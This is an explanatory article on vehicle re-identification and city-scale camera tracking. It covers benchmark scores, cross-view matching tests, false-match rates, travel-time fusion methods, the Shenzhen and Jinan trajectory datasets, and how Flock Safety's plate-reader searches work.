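Wang and colleagues report 84.7% mAP and 97.4% Rank-1 for DiffReID on VeRi-776. All 18 methods in their table have a Rank-1 accuracy between 95.3% and 97.7%. One of the older methods, from *Parsing-based View-aware Embedding Network for Vehicle Re-Identification* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020), has 79.5% mAP and 95.6% Rank-1. DiffReID, six years later, is 5.2 points higher in mAP but only 1.8 points higher in Rank-1, which is about 30 of the 1,678 queries.

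*FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surpassed DiffReID's result in the same month, reaching 87.8% mAP and 98.3% Rank-1. At that Rank-1 score, the top-ranked picture is wrong for fewer than 30 queries. Ben Mabrouk and colleagues describe Rank-1 scores on recent benchmarks as often saturated and compare methods by mAP instead.

Small differences in mAP don't mean much either. CLIP-ReID's score on VeRi-776 is 84.5% in the DiffReID paper, 84.1% in the one by Ben Mabrouk and colleagues and 83.3% in the FM-ReID paper, so a new method that beats it by half a point may be no better. Scores also depend on whether a paper uses re-ranking, a second pass that re-sorts the gallery by how similar its pictures are to one another. None of the scores in these three papers includes it.

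### How a high Rank-1 can hide missed pictures

Each test vehicle in VeRi-776 has about 58 pictures in the gallery. A search counts as a Rank-1 success if any one of them is ranked first, regardless of where the others rank. That picture can be the easiest to match, perhaps one taken from the same angle in the same light.

For example, a gallery might contain ten pictures of the car in a query. Five are front views, like the query, and the model ranks them first to fifth. The other five are rear views, and the model ranks them 101st to 105th, behind 95 pictures of other cars. The query counts as a Rank-1 success, but its average precision is only 0.54. Someone who looked only at the first page of results would see nothing wrong with the top matches but would miss the five rear views, which are half the sightings.

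Published results show the same gap. Group-sensitive triplet embedding, the 2018 method, lets a car's front and rear views form separate clusters. Tang and colleagues list it at 96.2% Rank-1 on VeRi-776 but only 59.5% mAP. This is roughly what one would expect, since views in the query's own cluster come first and the rest can fall well behind. However, other methods in the same table have a higher mAP and a Rank-1 of only about 90%, so differences in how researchers scored the methods may also explain part of the gap.

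In the usual VehicleID test, as Meng and colleagues describe it, the gallery holds one randomly chosen picture of each vehicle, so a system that fails to match that picture has no easier one of the same vehicle to find. FM-ReID gets 87.4% Rank-1 accuracy on this test, against 98.3% on VeRi-776, even though the VehicleID gallery contains far fewer pictures.

Zheng and colleagues also measure how far down the ranking the last correct picture appears. For each query, they divide the number of correct pictures by the rank of the last one, so a perfect ranking scores 100%. On LCRI-1K, the transformer TransReID had a Rank-1 of 84.3% and an mAP of 56.4%, but scored 2.8% on this measure. With about 85 correct pictures per vehicle, 2.8% means that the last one typically ranked around 3,000th in a gallery of 24,450.

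Searches are more accurate with more query pictures. When Zheng and colleagues gave TransReID three pictures of the wanted vehicle and averaged their feature vectors, its mAP rose to 66.2% and its score on the hardest match to 14.0%. Their own method, which learns how to combine the three pictures, reached 69.2% and 17.6%, though at 17.6% the last correct picture is still around 480th in the ranking.

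The most useful score depends on the purpose of the search. A detective who has a blurred picture of a car and wants a clearer one needs only one good match, so Rank-1 is the relevant score. Reconstructing the car's journey requires finding all the sightings, so mAP and the hardest-match score are better guides.

### Matching opposite ends of a vehicle

Mots'oehli and Babeli built Front2Back-ReID to test the most difficult change of view, between a vehicle's front and its rear. As they drove through five South African cities, a vehicle ahead would appear in their front camera, pass out of sight, and then appear in their rear camera, usually showing its other end. The benchmark has 500 of these handovers between cameras, from 20 recordings totalling about 1.9 hours of driving.

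For each handover, the model is given a picture from the front camera and must pick the same vehicle from the candidates in a later picture from the rear camera. Each handover has at least three candidates, exactly one of which is right, and 335 of the 500 have six or more. Some candidates are not vehicles. These galleries are very small, and the model never has to judge whether the right vehicle is present.

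| Who or what chose | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 17.8% |
| Colour histogram | 47.6% |
| DINOv2 | 49.4% |
| SigLIP2 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the best vision-language model | 76.6% |
| People, shown the vehicle cut out of the scene | 92.2% |
| People, shown the whole scene | 94.0% |

With so few candidates, colour alone was enough almost half the time.

SigLIP2 turns each picture into a vector and picks the picture with the closest match. GPT-5.5 can process the pictures together and reason about them, but its lead of 2.6 points is too small to show that it is more accurate. GPT-5.5 was right on 81 handovers that SigLIP2 got wrong, and the reverse was true for 68. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 2.2-point lead for SigLIP2 to a 7.4-point lead for GPT-5.5.

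The 25 people who took part did much better than both. They usually took seven or eight seconds to give a right answer and about 20 to give a wrong one. They still got 93.2% right on the third of cases where the vehicle was smallest in the rear picture. Every model did worse on those, and Llama 4 Scout fell to 38.7%.

People also did slightly better with the whole scene than with a crop of just the vehicle, whereas nearly all the models did worse, by 6.6 to 16.4 points when they answered without reasoning. Either the surroundings or the vehicle's smaller size in the whole scene could explain the models' lower scores, and the test can't separate the two. The one model that scored the same either way, LLaVA-OneVision, had chosen the first candidate every time.

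In a third version of the test, Mots'oehli and Babeli replaced the front-camera picture with a black silhouette on a white background, which kept the outline but removed colour, texture, lights, windows and markings. GPT-5.5's score fell from 74.8% to 36.8% without reasoning, and from 76.6% to 43.8% with reasoning. Both silhouette scores are well above chance, so the outline carries some information, such as that the vehicle is a bus, but the model had relied mostly on the details that were removed.

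The silhouette test probably overstates the loss somewhat, because the model had to compare a black shape with ordinary colour photographs of the candidates, which it would rarely have done in training. Still, Ginige and colleagues describe a similar drop on thermal and low-light pictures, where existing methods do much worse without colour and texture. Daytime scores are therefore a poor guide to how well software matches vehicles at night, and only two of the 500 handovers were at night.

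Mots'oehli and Babeli ran the models between 24 June and 5 July 2026. Stronger vision-language models have come out since and may well score higher. None of the tested models was specially trained to match vehicles, so the results don't apply directly to a system like DiffReID.

### Larger galleries

The candidates in Front2Back-ReID fit into one picture. Following one method across several tests helps show what happens as the gallery grows. *Vehicle Re-Identification* (Kumar, Weill and colleagues, 2019) describes a small network trained with the triplet loss and tested on VERI-Wild, which has test sets of three sizes. Tang and colleagues report results for the same method on VeRi-776 and CityFlow.

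| Test | Vehicles in the gallery | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERI-Wild, small | 3,000 | 84.2% | 70.5% |
| VERI-Wild, medium | 5,000 | 78.2% | 62.8% |
| VERI-Wild, large | 10,000 | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| VeRi-776 | 200 | 90.0% | 67.0% |
| CityFlow | 333 | 50.1% | 30.8% |

The three VERI-Wild tests use the same cameras and differ mainly in the number of vehicles. When that number slightly more than tripled, the method's Rank-1 fell by 14 points and its mAP by 19 points.

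Accuracy falls as the gallery grows because a larger gallery contains more look-alikes. Lou and colleagues report that 55% of the vehicles in VERI-Wild are saloons and 29% are white. If colour and body type were independent, there would be about 480 white saloons in the small test and 1,600 in the large one. For a query image of a white saloon, the large test would then contain about three times as many similar cars that could be ranked above the correct match. Newer models would score higher at every gallery size, but they would face the same increase in look-alikes.

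Even the large test, for which *Strength in Diversity* (2023) reports a gallery of 128,517 pictures, is much smaller than the raw collection of 12 million, which is about 93 times as large. A police force searching that network would have to search the whole collection, including the pictures that volunteers later discarded.

CityFlow shows that size is only part of the problem. It has 333 test vehicles, and yet the same method did far worse on it than on 10,000 vehicles in VERI-Wild. Tang and colleagues tried many other combinations of network and loss function, and none of them reached 35% mAP. They blame changes of viewpoint for most of the failures. (They counted only the first 100 results for each query, which lowers the mAP a little.)

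### Unfamiliar cameras and vehicles

In all the tests so far that involved training, the training pictures came from the same dataset as the test pictures, and usually from the same cameras. But a company selling re-identification software to a new city may have no labelled pictures from there. Ben Mabrouk and colleagues simulated this situation by training three leading models on VERI-Wild and testing them on VeRi-776.

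| Model | Trained on VeRi-776 | Trained on VERI-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| TransReID | 81.3% | 63.5% |
| CLIP-ReID | 84.1% | 63.1% |
| RotTrans | 80.4% | 63.9% |

Mean average precision (mAP) on VeRi-776 falls by 16 to 21 points when the models are trained on VERI-Wild instead, even though VERI-Wild is much larger and its vehicles look similar. CLIP-ReID scored about three points higher than the other two models on familiar cameras but came last on unfamiliar ones, so a buyer who chose it for its benchmark score would have gained nothing there. Leaving out the camera and viewpoint inputs may account for part of the drop.

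Ben Mabrouk and colleagues suspected that the models also relied on having seen near-copies of the test vehicles in training. To check, they trained the models again on only saloons, people carriers, vans, SUVs and estate cars, then tested them separately on new vehicles of those types and on types the models had never seen, such as hatchbacks, buses, lorries and pick-ups. Each query was a front view, and the gallery held two front views and two rear views of each vehicle.

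On VERI-Wild, the three models scored between 98.6% and 99.1% mAP on the familiar types and between 65.7% and 70% on the unfamiliar ones. When the gallery held only rear views, they still scored about 97% on the familiar types, but between 50% and 57% on the unfamiliar ones. On VeRi-776, scores on the unfamiliar types fell to about 45%. So the models had learned how the front and rear of a saloon go together, and this didn't carry over to a hatchback.

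The split is a harder test than most real cases, since any system on sale would have been trained on common types such as hatchbacks. Unfamiliar types may also be harder to tell apart for reasons unrelated to training. But every city has some vehicles that are rare in the training data, such as local taxis, minibuses or new models, and a system's average score would not show its errors on them.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep-Learning-based Vehicle Re-Identification* (2024), the newer VERI-Wild 2.0 test uses 174 cameras for training and 100 different ones for testing. This makes it a better test of how well a system works with cameras it wasn't trained on, though both sets belong to the same surveillance system in one urban area.

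### False matches in a city-wide search

A ranking always has a top picture, even when none of the pictures show the wanted car. A system that sends alerts or returns a short list therefore needs a cut-off for how close a picture must be to the query to be reported. The false-match rate is the share of pictures of other cars that pass this cut-off. Rank-1 and mAP don't measure this rate, so the numbers in the next calculation are only an illustration.

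Suppose that a city has stored 100,000 sightings of other cars in a day, and that 1 in 10,000 of them gets past the cut-off by mistake:

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

The search returns about ten wrong candidates. If the wanted car passed three cameras and the system finds all three sightings, the list has about 13 entries, and fewer than a quarter are right. If the car never passed a camera, the list has about ten entries, all wrong. The detective can't tell from the length of the list which has happened. Even at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a search of 30 such days would return about 300 wrong candidates.

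The rate is also an average over many queries. A yellow van with a ladder on the roof might produce no false matches, while a grey hatchback of a popular model might produce dozens. Errors also tend to repeat, because a look-alike that drives past the same camera every morning can appear on the list every day. Ten wrong sightings might therefore come from only two or three cars.

A stricter cut-off removes wrong candidates, but it also removes right ones. As a rough guide, the LCRI-1K results imply that TransReID would have to return about 3,000 pictures to include every right picture of a typical vehicle, and around 2,900 of them would be wrong. At that false-match rate, about one in eight, a gallery of 100,000 sightings would produce some 12,000 wrong candidates. A system can reach a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 only by missing some sightings of the vehicle, and how many it would miss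 depends on the cameras and the traffic.

Investigators can also shorten the list by ruling out sightings too far apart for one car to have made the trip, and a legible plate in any of the pictures may settle the question. They can also compare the candidates by eye. People did well at this in Front2Back-ReID, but they were choosing among a handful of vehicles in traffic. A list from re-identification software is harder to check because the software has already picked out the cars that look most like the wanted one.

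The benchmark scores show only that good software will usually put a correct picture at or near the top of its results when the wanted car is in the gallery and the cameras and vehicles resemble those in the training data. They don't measure how likely the top picture is to be correct in a city-wide search, which also depends on whether the car is in the gallery and how many others look like it. Measuring that would require a gallery of millions of uncleaned pictures, some queries with no correct answer, and a count of false matches at a fixed cut-off. None of the tests described here does this, so a match on appearance alone is a lead to check before anyone stops a driver.

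## How sightings from many cameras are joined into one journey

A car that passes one camera can reach only a few others in the next few minutes. Systems that rebuild journeys use this limit to rule out most of the look-alikes that make a city-wide search by appearance unreliable. They track each car within each camera's view, compare the tracks across cameras, and group those that seem to belong to the same vehicle. Sorting a group by time gives the vehicle's trajectory, its path through the camera network.

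### From video frames to tracks

A camera recording ten frames a second takes 80 pictures of a car that stays in view for eight seconds. The system first links these pictures into a track, which records where the car was in each frame. *Scalable and Real-time Multi-Camera Vehicle Detection, Re-Identification, and Tracking* (Khorramshahi, Shenoy and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system for US traffic cameras. It uses a car's position and speed to predict where the car will be in the next frame, then looks near that spot for a similar-looking vehicle.

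A track holds more information than a single picture, but a plain average of its 80 feature vectors would lose some of it. A distant car moves slowly across the image, so most of the frames may show it small and without detail. Khorramshahi and colleagues therefore trained a small network to weight each frame. The result is one vector of 2,048 numbers per track, which the system stores with when and where the track began and ended.

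Each camera also affects the vectors of the cars it records, because they all appear on the same stretch of road from the same angle. Averaging the vectors of many cars from one camera evens out the differences between cars and leaves mostly the camera's effect. Subtracting part of that average from each vector raised Rank-1 accuracy from 62.9% to 64.0% on validation tracks from the CityFlow dataset.

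### Comparing and grouping the tracks

The system then gives each pair of tracks a similarity score, which it sets to zero if the pair breaks a rule about how traffic moves. Two tracks from the same camera never match, on the assumption that a car doesn't return to a camera it has passed. A car can't appear at two cameras at once unless their views overlap. The two cameras must also be neighbours, and the direction of travel must be consistent between them.

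For pairs that pass, Khorramshahi and colleagues multiply the visual similarity by a score for speed:

similarity = (1 − |fᵢ − fⱼ| / 2) × s(v)

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the two vectors, scaled to length 1, and v is the average speed the car would have needed to get from one camera to the other. The score s(v) peaks at half the maximum plausible speed and falls to zero at a standstill and at the maximum. If the maximum is 80 km/h and the cameras are 1 km apart, a gap of 90 seconds means 40 km/h and gets the full score, a gap of 60 seconds gets three quarters of it, and a gap of 40 seconds gets zero. The curve is crude, since a car moving at 10 km/h in a traffic jam would get less than half the full score.

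Nobody knows in advance how many vehicles passed, so the system groups the tracks by hierarchical clustering. Every track starts as its own cluster, and the software repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until no pair is similar enough. For example, track A might come from the first camera, B and C from the second, and D from the third. If the similarity scores are 0.8 for A and B, 0.7 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and D, the software joins A to B first. It then can't add C, because one car should have only one track at the second camera. D joins next, and the software treats A, B and D as one vehicle. But if C was the same car as A, the first merge was wrong, and it keeps C out of the cluster.

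Researchers usually score the result with IDF1, which combines two percentages. Identity precision is the share of the system's vehicle boxes that carry the right identity, and identity recall is the share of the true boxes that the system identified correctly. IDF1 is their harmonic mean:

IDF1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a CityFlow test with six cameras and 200 seconds of video, Khorramshahi and colleagues scored 48.1% without the rules on neighbouring cameras and direction. Restricting matches to neighbouring cameras raised this to 58.7%, and checking the direction raised it to 67.5%. Together, the two rules added 19 points without any change to the model that compares appearance. Tuning the settings then brought the score to 71.9%.

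That model was much less accurate on ordinary traffic cameras, many of which supply images of only 320 × 240 pixels. Its rank-1 accuracy on them was 34.6%, on a validation set of 75 vehicles. The researchers ran a prototype of the whole system live on such cameras and show a car that it matched at three of them, but they measured its cross-camera tracking performance only on the clearer CityFlow video.

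### Learning which cameras connect

Writing such rules by hand requires a map and some knowledge of the traffic. Kim, Na and colleagues learned them from examples instead in *Spatial-temporal Vehicle Re-identification* (2023). For each pair of the 20 cameras in VeRi-776, they took the training vehicles known to have passed both and made a histogram of the times between the two sightings. A tall, narrow peak means that many cars drive straight from one camera to the other. A few scattered entries suggest that little traffic goes between them.

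The 20 cameras form 380 pairs, counting each direction separately, and some pairs share very few cars. If only one car made the trip, in four minutes, it would be rash to conclude that every car takes exactly four minutes. Kim and colleagues therefore smooth each histogram into a probability curve:

p(Δt) = (1/Z) Σ h(τ) K(τ − Δt)

The number of cars with time difference τ is h(τ), Z is the total number of cars, and K is a bell curve that spreads each car's time over neighbouring times. The width of the bell curve depends on N, the number of examples:

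σ = max(20 e^(−N/12), 1)

The unit of σ is one histogram bar, which covers 100 video frames. With a single example, σ is about 18 bars, so the curve is nearly flat and uninformative. With 36 or more examples, σ shrinks to one bar and the curve keeps its peak.

This method needs labelled examples of cars that passed both cameras, and a city with thousands of cameras won't have them for every pair. *Edge Assisted Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking Framework for Real-Time and Scalable Deployment* (Lin, Lockyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn the connections without labels. The software groups the points where tracks begin and end in each camera's picture to find where cars enter and leave the view. It pairs each exit with the best-fitting entry at the next camera. Then it matches cars between the two with a very strict appearance threshold, treats those matches as correct, and builds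 the travel-time curve from them. On a network of four cameras, the curves closely followed those from human labels.

### Combining travel time with appearance

The simplest way to use the curve is to multiply the visual similarity by the probability of the observed time difference. Kim and colleagues tested this on VeRi-776 along with their own method, a small fusion network that learns how much weight to give the similarity and the probability.

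| Method | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 96.96% | 81.91% |
| Appearance multiplied by travel-time probability | 95.77% | 85.47% |
| Fusion network, one point on the curve | 98.21% | 89.66% |
| Fusion network, 21 points on the curve | 99.64% | 92.79% |

Multiplying the visual similarity by the travel-time probability raised mean average precision but lowered Rank-1 accuracy. One likely reason for the drop is that a car that stopped for petrol arrives at an improbable time, and multiplying by a number near zero gives even an excellent visual match a low score. Kim and colleagues point out that the two numbers are on different scales and that either can be wrong. Their fusion network takes the visual similarity and the probability curve's values around the observed time, and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. With 21 of those values, the number of queries with a wrong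 top picture fell from about 51 of 1,678 to 6.

The gain of almost 11 points in mAP matters more for rebuilding journeys, because it means the car's other sightings also moved up the list.

The test gave the method two advantages, though. The cameras in VeRi-776 recorded for one hour of one afternoon, so the travel times in the test were much like those in training, and a curve learned from them might be wrong at rush hour or during roadworks. The researchers also trained the fusion network on pairs from the test vehicles. Cross-validation kept the training pairs separate from the scoring pairs, but the methods they compared it with were not trained on this gallery.

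Lin and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence by subtraction, so an unusual travel time makes a match less attractive without ruling it out:

cost = (1 − visual similarity) − p(Δt)

The software accepts the pairs of tracks with the lowest mismatch scores first, uses each track once per pair of cameras, and rejects any match that scores above 0.4. On the CityFlow test, adding the learned connections and travel times raised IDF1 from 43.7% to 54.5%. The constraint removed many wrong links, which raised precision from 40.7% to 75.4%, but it also removed some right ones, and recall fell from 47.1% to 42.7%.

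### A smaller gallery

Take again the city that stores 100,000 sightings of other cars in a day, where a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 gave about ten wrong candidates. Now suppose that a camera has just recorded the grey hatchback, and that the car could reach five other cameras in the next 20 minutes. If each of these records two cars a minute, 5 × 20 × 2 = 200 sightings are possible, and the expected number of wrong candidates is

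200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02

A wrong candidate would turn up in about one search in 50. The operator could even use a looser cut-off, with a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000. That would still produce only one wrong candidate per five searches on average, and it would find more of the blurred pictures and rear views that a strict cut-off misses.

All of this assumes that the car keeps moving. If the driver parks for eight hours, a 20-minute window misses the car. An eight-hour window would find it, but at the same traffic level it contains 4,800 sightings and, on average, about 0.5 wrong candidates. Errors also add up along the route. With 20-minute windows and the strict cut-off, a journey with nine links has an expected 0.18 wrong candidates. If the system follows one of them, it will search around the wrong place from then on.

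The 200 cars may not be typical either. Near a taxi depot, many of them could be the same model and colour, and the false-match rate would be far above the city's average.

### Fifty million records in Shenzhen and Jinan

The largest test of these ideas with published results comes from two Chinese cities. *City-scale Vehicle Trajectory Data from Traffic Camera Videos* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses data that the AI company SenseTime supplied from Shenzhen and the traffic authority supplied from Jinan.

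| City and date | Cameras | Hours | Vehicle records | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, 4 November 2020 | 441 | 8 am to 8 pm | 4 million | 568,803 |
| Shenzhen, 16 April 2021 | 1,460 | 8 am to 8 pm | 13 million | 1,649,085 |
| Shenzhen, 24 August 2021 | 1,460 | 8 am to 8 pm | 14 million | 1,686,464 |
| Jinan, 17 October 2022 | 1,838 | all day | 19 million | 1,184,417 |

The total is over 3,000 cameras, four days and about 5 million trajectories. Software took one frame from each video every two seconds and cropped an image of each vehicle from it. The researchers received feature vectors instead of pictures, a step they describe as anonymisation.

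They placed each camera on a road map, at the nearest junction within 20 metres. Comparing every record in a city with every other would have taken too much computation, so they divided each city into regions of hundreds of cameras. They also processed strips along the boundaries separately, so that a trajectory recovered in a strip could link the two parts of a journey that a boundary had cut.

Each record has up to three vectors. The first describes the whole vehicle's appearance, and the second describes a close crop of its number plate. The third, which they call the dynamic feature, starts as a copy of the first and changes as the system learns which journeys are plausible. The similarity of two records is a weighted average:

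S = (wₐ a + wₚ p + w_d d) / (wₐ + wₚ + w_d)

In this formula, a, p and d are the cosine similarities of the appearance, plate and dynamic vectors. The plate has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, so this was not plate-free tracking. The researchers chose these weights because different cars can look alike and one car can look very different in changing light.

Suppose two records of one car, taken in different light, have an appearance similarity of 0.6 and a plate similarity of 0.95. With the dynamic vector still equal to the appearance vector, the total is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. The system groups records whose total is above 0.8, so it joins these two. Two different cars of the same model might score 0.95 on appearance but only 0.5 on the plate. Their total would be 0.59, so the system would keep them apart.

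If either record has no usable plate image, the formula drops the plate and averages the other two similarities. The two look-alikes would then score 0.95 and count as one car. When a van hides the plate, as in the retail park, the system loses most of the information that distinguishes the grey hatchback from others of its model.

### Why the system did not read the plates

The plate vector describes how the plate looks, and the software never converts it into characters. Yu and colleagues avoid plate reading because poor resolution, bad light and obstructions leave many records with no reading at all, and because plate readers confuse characters such as 0 and D when the picture is poor. They cite an earlier study in which a plate reader got fewer than 10% of traffic-camera snapshots completely right.

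Plate vectors help when the software misreads a plate. One wrong character makes two readings of the same plate differ, but two blurred pictures of it can still produce similar vectors. The software still has to find the plate in each picture.

### Grouping the records and choosing a route

To group millions of records, the system first finds each record's 128 nearest neighbours by appearance and by plate. It then goes through the records once. Each record joins the most similar cluster among those that contain its neighbours, if its average similarity to that cluster's records exceeds 0.8. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.

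A cluster shows only the junctions where cameras saw the car, and several routes may connect two of them. The researchers compared these routes by their probability:

P(route | observations) ∝ P(route | start, end, hour) × P(travel time | route, hour)

The first factor measures how popular the route is. It multiplies the probabilities of each turn along the way, given where the driver is heading. The second measures how well the observed time Δt fits the usual time T for that route:

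P(travel time | route, hour) = exp(−(T/Δt − 1)² / 2σ²)

Both factors came from data on drivers who used Amap, a Chinese navigation app. For Shenzhen, the company provided about 2.1 million GPS journeys by 825,000 users over two weeks. At junctions that few of these journeys passed through, the model kept the turn probabilities close to equal so that a handful of drivers couldn't determine them.

For example, 70% of drivers might take a six-minute main road and 30% a ten-minute back road. A car arrives after ten minutes. With σ at 0.25, the time factor is 0.28 for the main road and 1 for the back road. The products are 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.19 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the model chooses the back road. But the driver may just as well have taken the main road and stopped for four minutes.

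The route model also corrects the clusters. If five sightings make a sensible journey and a sixth would require crossing the city in three minutes, the system marks the sixth as noise and pushes its dynamic vector away from the cluster's average. It tries adding stray records that look similar and would fit the journey, and pulls their dynamic vectors closer. Then it clusters everything again. This feedback matters most when a plate is missing, because the dynamic vector's share of the similarity score then rises from a tenth to a half.

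### How accurate the trajectories were

For one of the Shenzhen days, Yu and colleagues had GPS tracks of 423 vehicles and 15,081 camera records with known identities. Clustering precision was 0.85, meaning that roughly 15 of every 100 records in a vehicle's cluster belonged to other vehicles. Recall was 0.87, so the cluster missed roughly 13 of every 100 of the vehicle's records. That is a considerable error rate for a system that could use plates. The researchers' earlier method performed almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.87.

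The new method improved the routes. One measure counts how many points someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the recovered route into the true one. The average was 17 with the new method and 21 with the earlier one. In the best example shown, the system matched all nine camera records along a journey of more than 10 km.

Accuracy also varied with the number of cameras. Yu and colleagues compared five regions of Shenzhen by the share of junctions with a camera, leaving out small residential streets. The F1 score in the table combines clustering precision and recall in the same way as IDF1.

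| Junctions with a camera | Clustering F1 | Route corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25.7% | 0.87 | 15.8 |
| 15.5% | 0.89 | 15.1 |
| 10.2% | 0.90 | 15.8 |
| 8.2% | 0.83 | 19.9 |
| 6.4% | 0.85 | 18.1 |

Reconstructed routes were about equally good in the three regions with cameras at more than a tenth of junctions. A city can therefore reconstruct much of its traffic without a camera at every junction. Extra cameras leave fewer gaps in a route but produce more records to sort, which may be why clustering was slightly worse in the region where cameras were densest.

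Jinan had no GPS tracks to check against, so the evidence there is indirect. The system found 963,125 vehicles, against an official weekday average of about 890,000. Its road speeds differed from Amap's by 7.7 km/h on average. Agreement on totals is weak evidence that the system linked sightings correctly, because it could count the cars on a road correctly while confusing one car with another.

The trajectories also begin at the first camera a car passes and end at the last, so they leave out the stretch between the driver's home and the nearest camera on the route. This gap is a problem for a traffic planner who needs exact origins and destinations, but it matters somewhat less to someone who already knows where the driver lives.

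### How one wrong link changes a journey

Suppose the grey hatchback passes three cameras a kilometre apart on a straight road. Between its second and third sightings, a look-alike passes a fourth camera, two kilometres north of the second. If the system puts the look-alike in the same cluster, it infers a route that includes the fourth camera. On a grid of streets, this replaces the last kilometre of the journey with a five-kilometre detour through places the driver never went.

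*VisionTraj* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes such a detour as the usual effect of a false match. A missed match instead leaves a gap that the software has to fill by guessing. Checking travel times catches a false match only when the detour would take longer than the time between sightings. If the hatchback's driver stopped for ten minutes between the second and third cameras, the false detour would fit the recorded times and the check would miss it.

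VisionTraj tries to find such errors by clustering the records twice. A strict threshold produces small clusters with few mistakes, and a looser one produces larger clusters that include more sightings but also more look-alikes. A network uses the strict cluster as a reference and gives every record in the looser one a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong. A transformer then generates the route one junction at a time, as a language model generates words, and gives less weight to records with low scores.

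It also uses the direction in which a car enters and leaves each junction, which it gets from the car's track in the camera's view. A car that leaves the second junction heading east has probably not gone to the fourth camera in the north.

On simulated traffic in a Shenzhen district, joining sightings by the shortest path gave a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.92, measured by the junctions on the route. VisionTraj raised precision to 0.90 with the same recall. Deleting every low-scoring record before drawing the shortest path gave the same precision as VisionTraj, but recall fell to 0.89 because some of the deleted records were correct.

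The gain was larger on a second dataset, which combined real camera records with invented routes: precision rose from 0.82 to 0.90. However, Li and colleagues had no video for these records and took the neighbouring junctions from the true route, so the model's input included part of the answer. The result on simulated traffic is better evidence, although it comes from only 50 test clusters.

Because wrong links spread in this way, some designers would rather miss a match than make a wrong one. Lin and colleagues' system can rejoin the pieces of a track that broke when a lorry hid the car, but only within tight limits on time, distance and appearance. They argue that a wrong merge "irreversibly corrupts the identity history", whereas leaving the pieces separate does less harm.

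Software that is too cautious about joining sightings breaks one journey into many fragments. In *So you think you can track?*, Gloudemans, Zachár and colleagues (2023) filmed 4.2 miles of motorway near Nashville with 234 overlapping cameras and used GPS to check 270 vehicle passes. Even in their best result, the software split each vehicle into about 48 identities on average. Nobody could use such data to follow a driver for long, which protects privacy but also means that an investigator would miss most of a journey.

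### Tracking in real time

Yu and colleagues processed recorded data, whereas a live system has to keep up with the traffic. Doubling the number of cameras doubles the work of detecting and following cars, but it quadruples the work of comparing every track with every other. Limiting the search to neighbouring cameras keeps the number of comparisons down.

Lin and colleagues moved most of the processing to a small computer beside each camera. The computer detects and tracks vehicles, computes their vectors, and sends only the vectors and tracking data to a central server. This takes about 0.2 megabytes per second for each camera, roughly 42 times less than the 10 or so needed to send pictures of the vehicles.

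The system runs continuously, but its results are delayed. The roadside computer waits for a car to leave the view before sending its track, which takes about 11 seconds on average. The server then matches tracks in batches about 167 seconds apart, so a typical result arrives about 90 seconds later. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover more than a kilometre. Most of the delay is spent waiting for the next batch, so more frequent batches would shorten it.

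In a laboratory test, one ordinary workstation handled 32 camera streams, made by replaying eight copies of the recordings from each of four cameras. The test shows that the workstation can keep up with that much data, but not how many mistakes the system would make with the greater variety of cars that 32 real cameras would record.

The four cameras belong to a dataset that the same group made because it found that earlier ones had easy scenes, low resolution and a narrow range of conditions (Lin, Lockyer and colleagues, 2025, *RoundaboutHD*). The new dataset has 40 minutes of high-resolution video around a roundabout, where cars follow curved paths, disappear behind one another and leave by several exits.

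The same system can score very differently on the two datasets. One built for a 2022 competition on CityFlow scored 84.4% IDF1 on CityFlow and 45.2% on RoundaboutHD, while the edge system scored 55.2% on CityFlow and 71.6% on RoundaboutHD. The competition system didn't have to run in real time. Lin and colleagues tuned the edge system's detector on RoundaboutHD, though they trained its appearance model on CityFlow pictures for the CityFlow test. Tang and colleagues, who made CityFlow, labelled only vehicles that passed at least two cameras, whereas a real network records many cars just once.

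The newest systems let people choose the vehicle in ordinary language. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to describe vehicles they wanted to follow, in *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track*. A language model turns each description into a structured request and generates follow-up questions when details are missing. Other software then finds matching vehicles and links them across cameras. On a four-camera part of CityFlow, M3Track reached 65.4% IDF1 on these requests.

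That score is a poor measure of how well M3Track joins journeys. Nguyen and colleagues scored it on each camera separately, so the score didn't drop if M3Track found the right car at two cameras but gave it a different identity at each. M3Track also needs cameras with overlapping views to link sightings, and it can't later recover a car that its detector misses at one camera.

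## How police and companies search by appearance

Police who want to find a car by its appearance mostly use commercial plate-reader networks, which store a picture of each vehicle along with its plate number. They usually run an attribute search, which filters the stored sightings by traits such as colour, make or a roof rack. Flock Safety's system is a useful example because the company describes its search tools in some detail, though mostly in marketing material.

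### From the roadside to the search screen

Flock's standard camera, the Falcon, runs on solar power and starts when it detects motion. It takes a snapshot as a vehicle passes, according to Flock Safety (2025). SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reports that the camera covers two lanes and can photograph a car moving at more than 60 mph.

The camera then sends the picture to remote servers. According to a brochure from Flock Safety, software there reads the plate and analyses the vehicle's other traits. It adds the traits to the record of the sighting, along with the plate number if that was legible.

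Police can use the record in two ways, the first of which is to receive alerts. The software checks each new sighting against hotlists, which include the FBI's national list of wanted vehicles, alerts for abducted children and missing older people, and lists that local forces compile. The brochure also advertises alerts based on a vehicle's traits, so an officer can be notified about a type of car without knowing its plate.

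The second is a search of past sightings. An officer chooses a place and a period, enters whatever is known about the car and looks through the pictures. Flock deletes records after 30 days unless the customer sets another period, and in August 2026 it began recommending seven days. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote that over 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week (Gioino, 2026, *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*).

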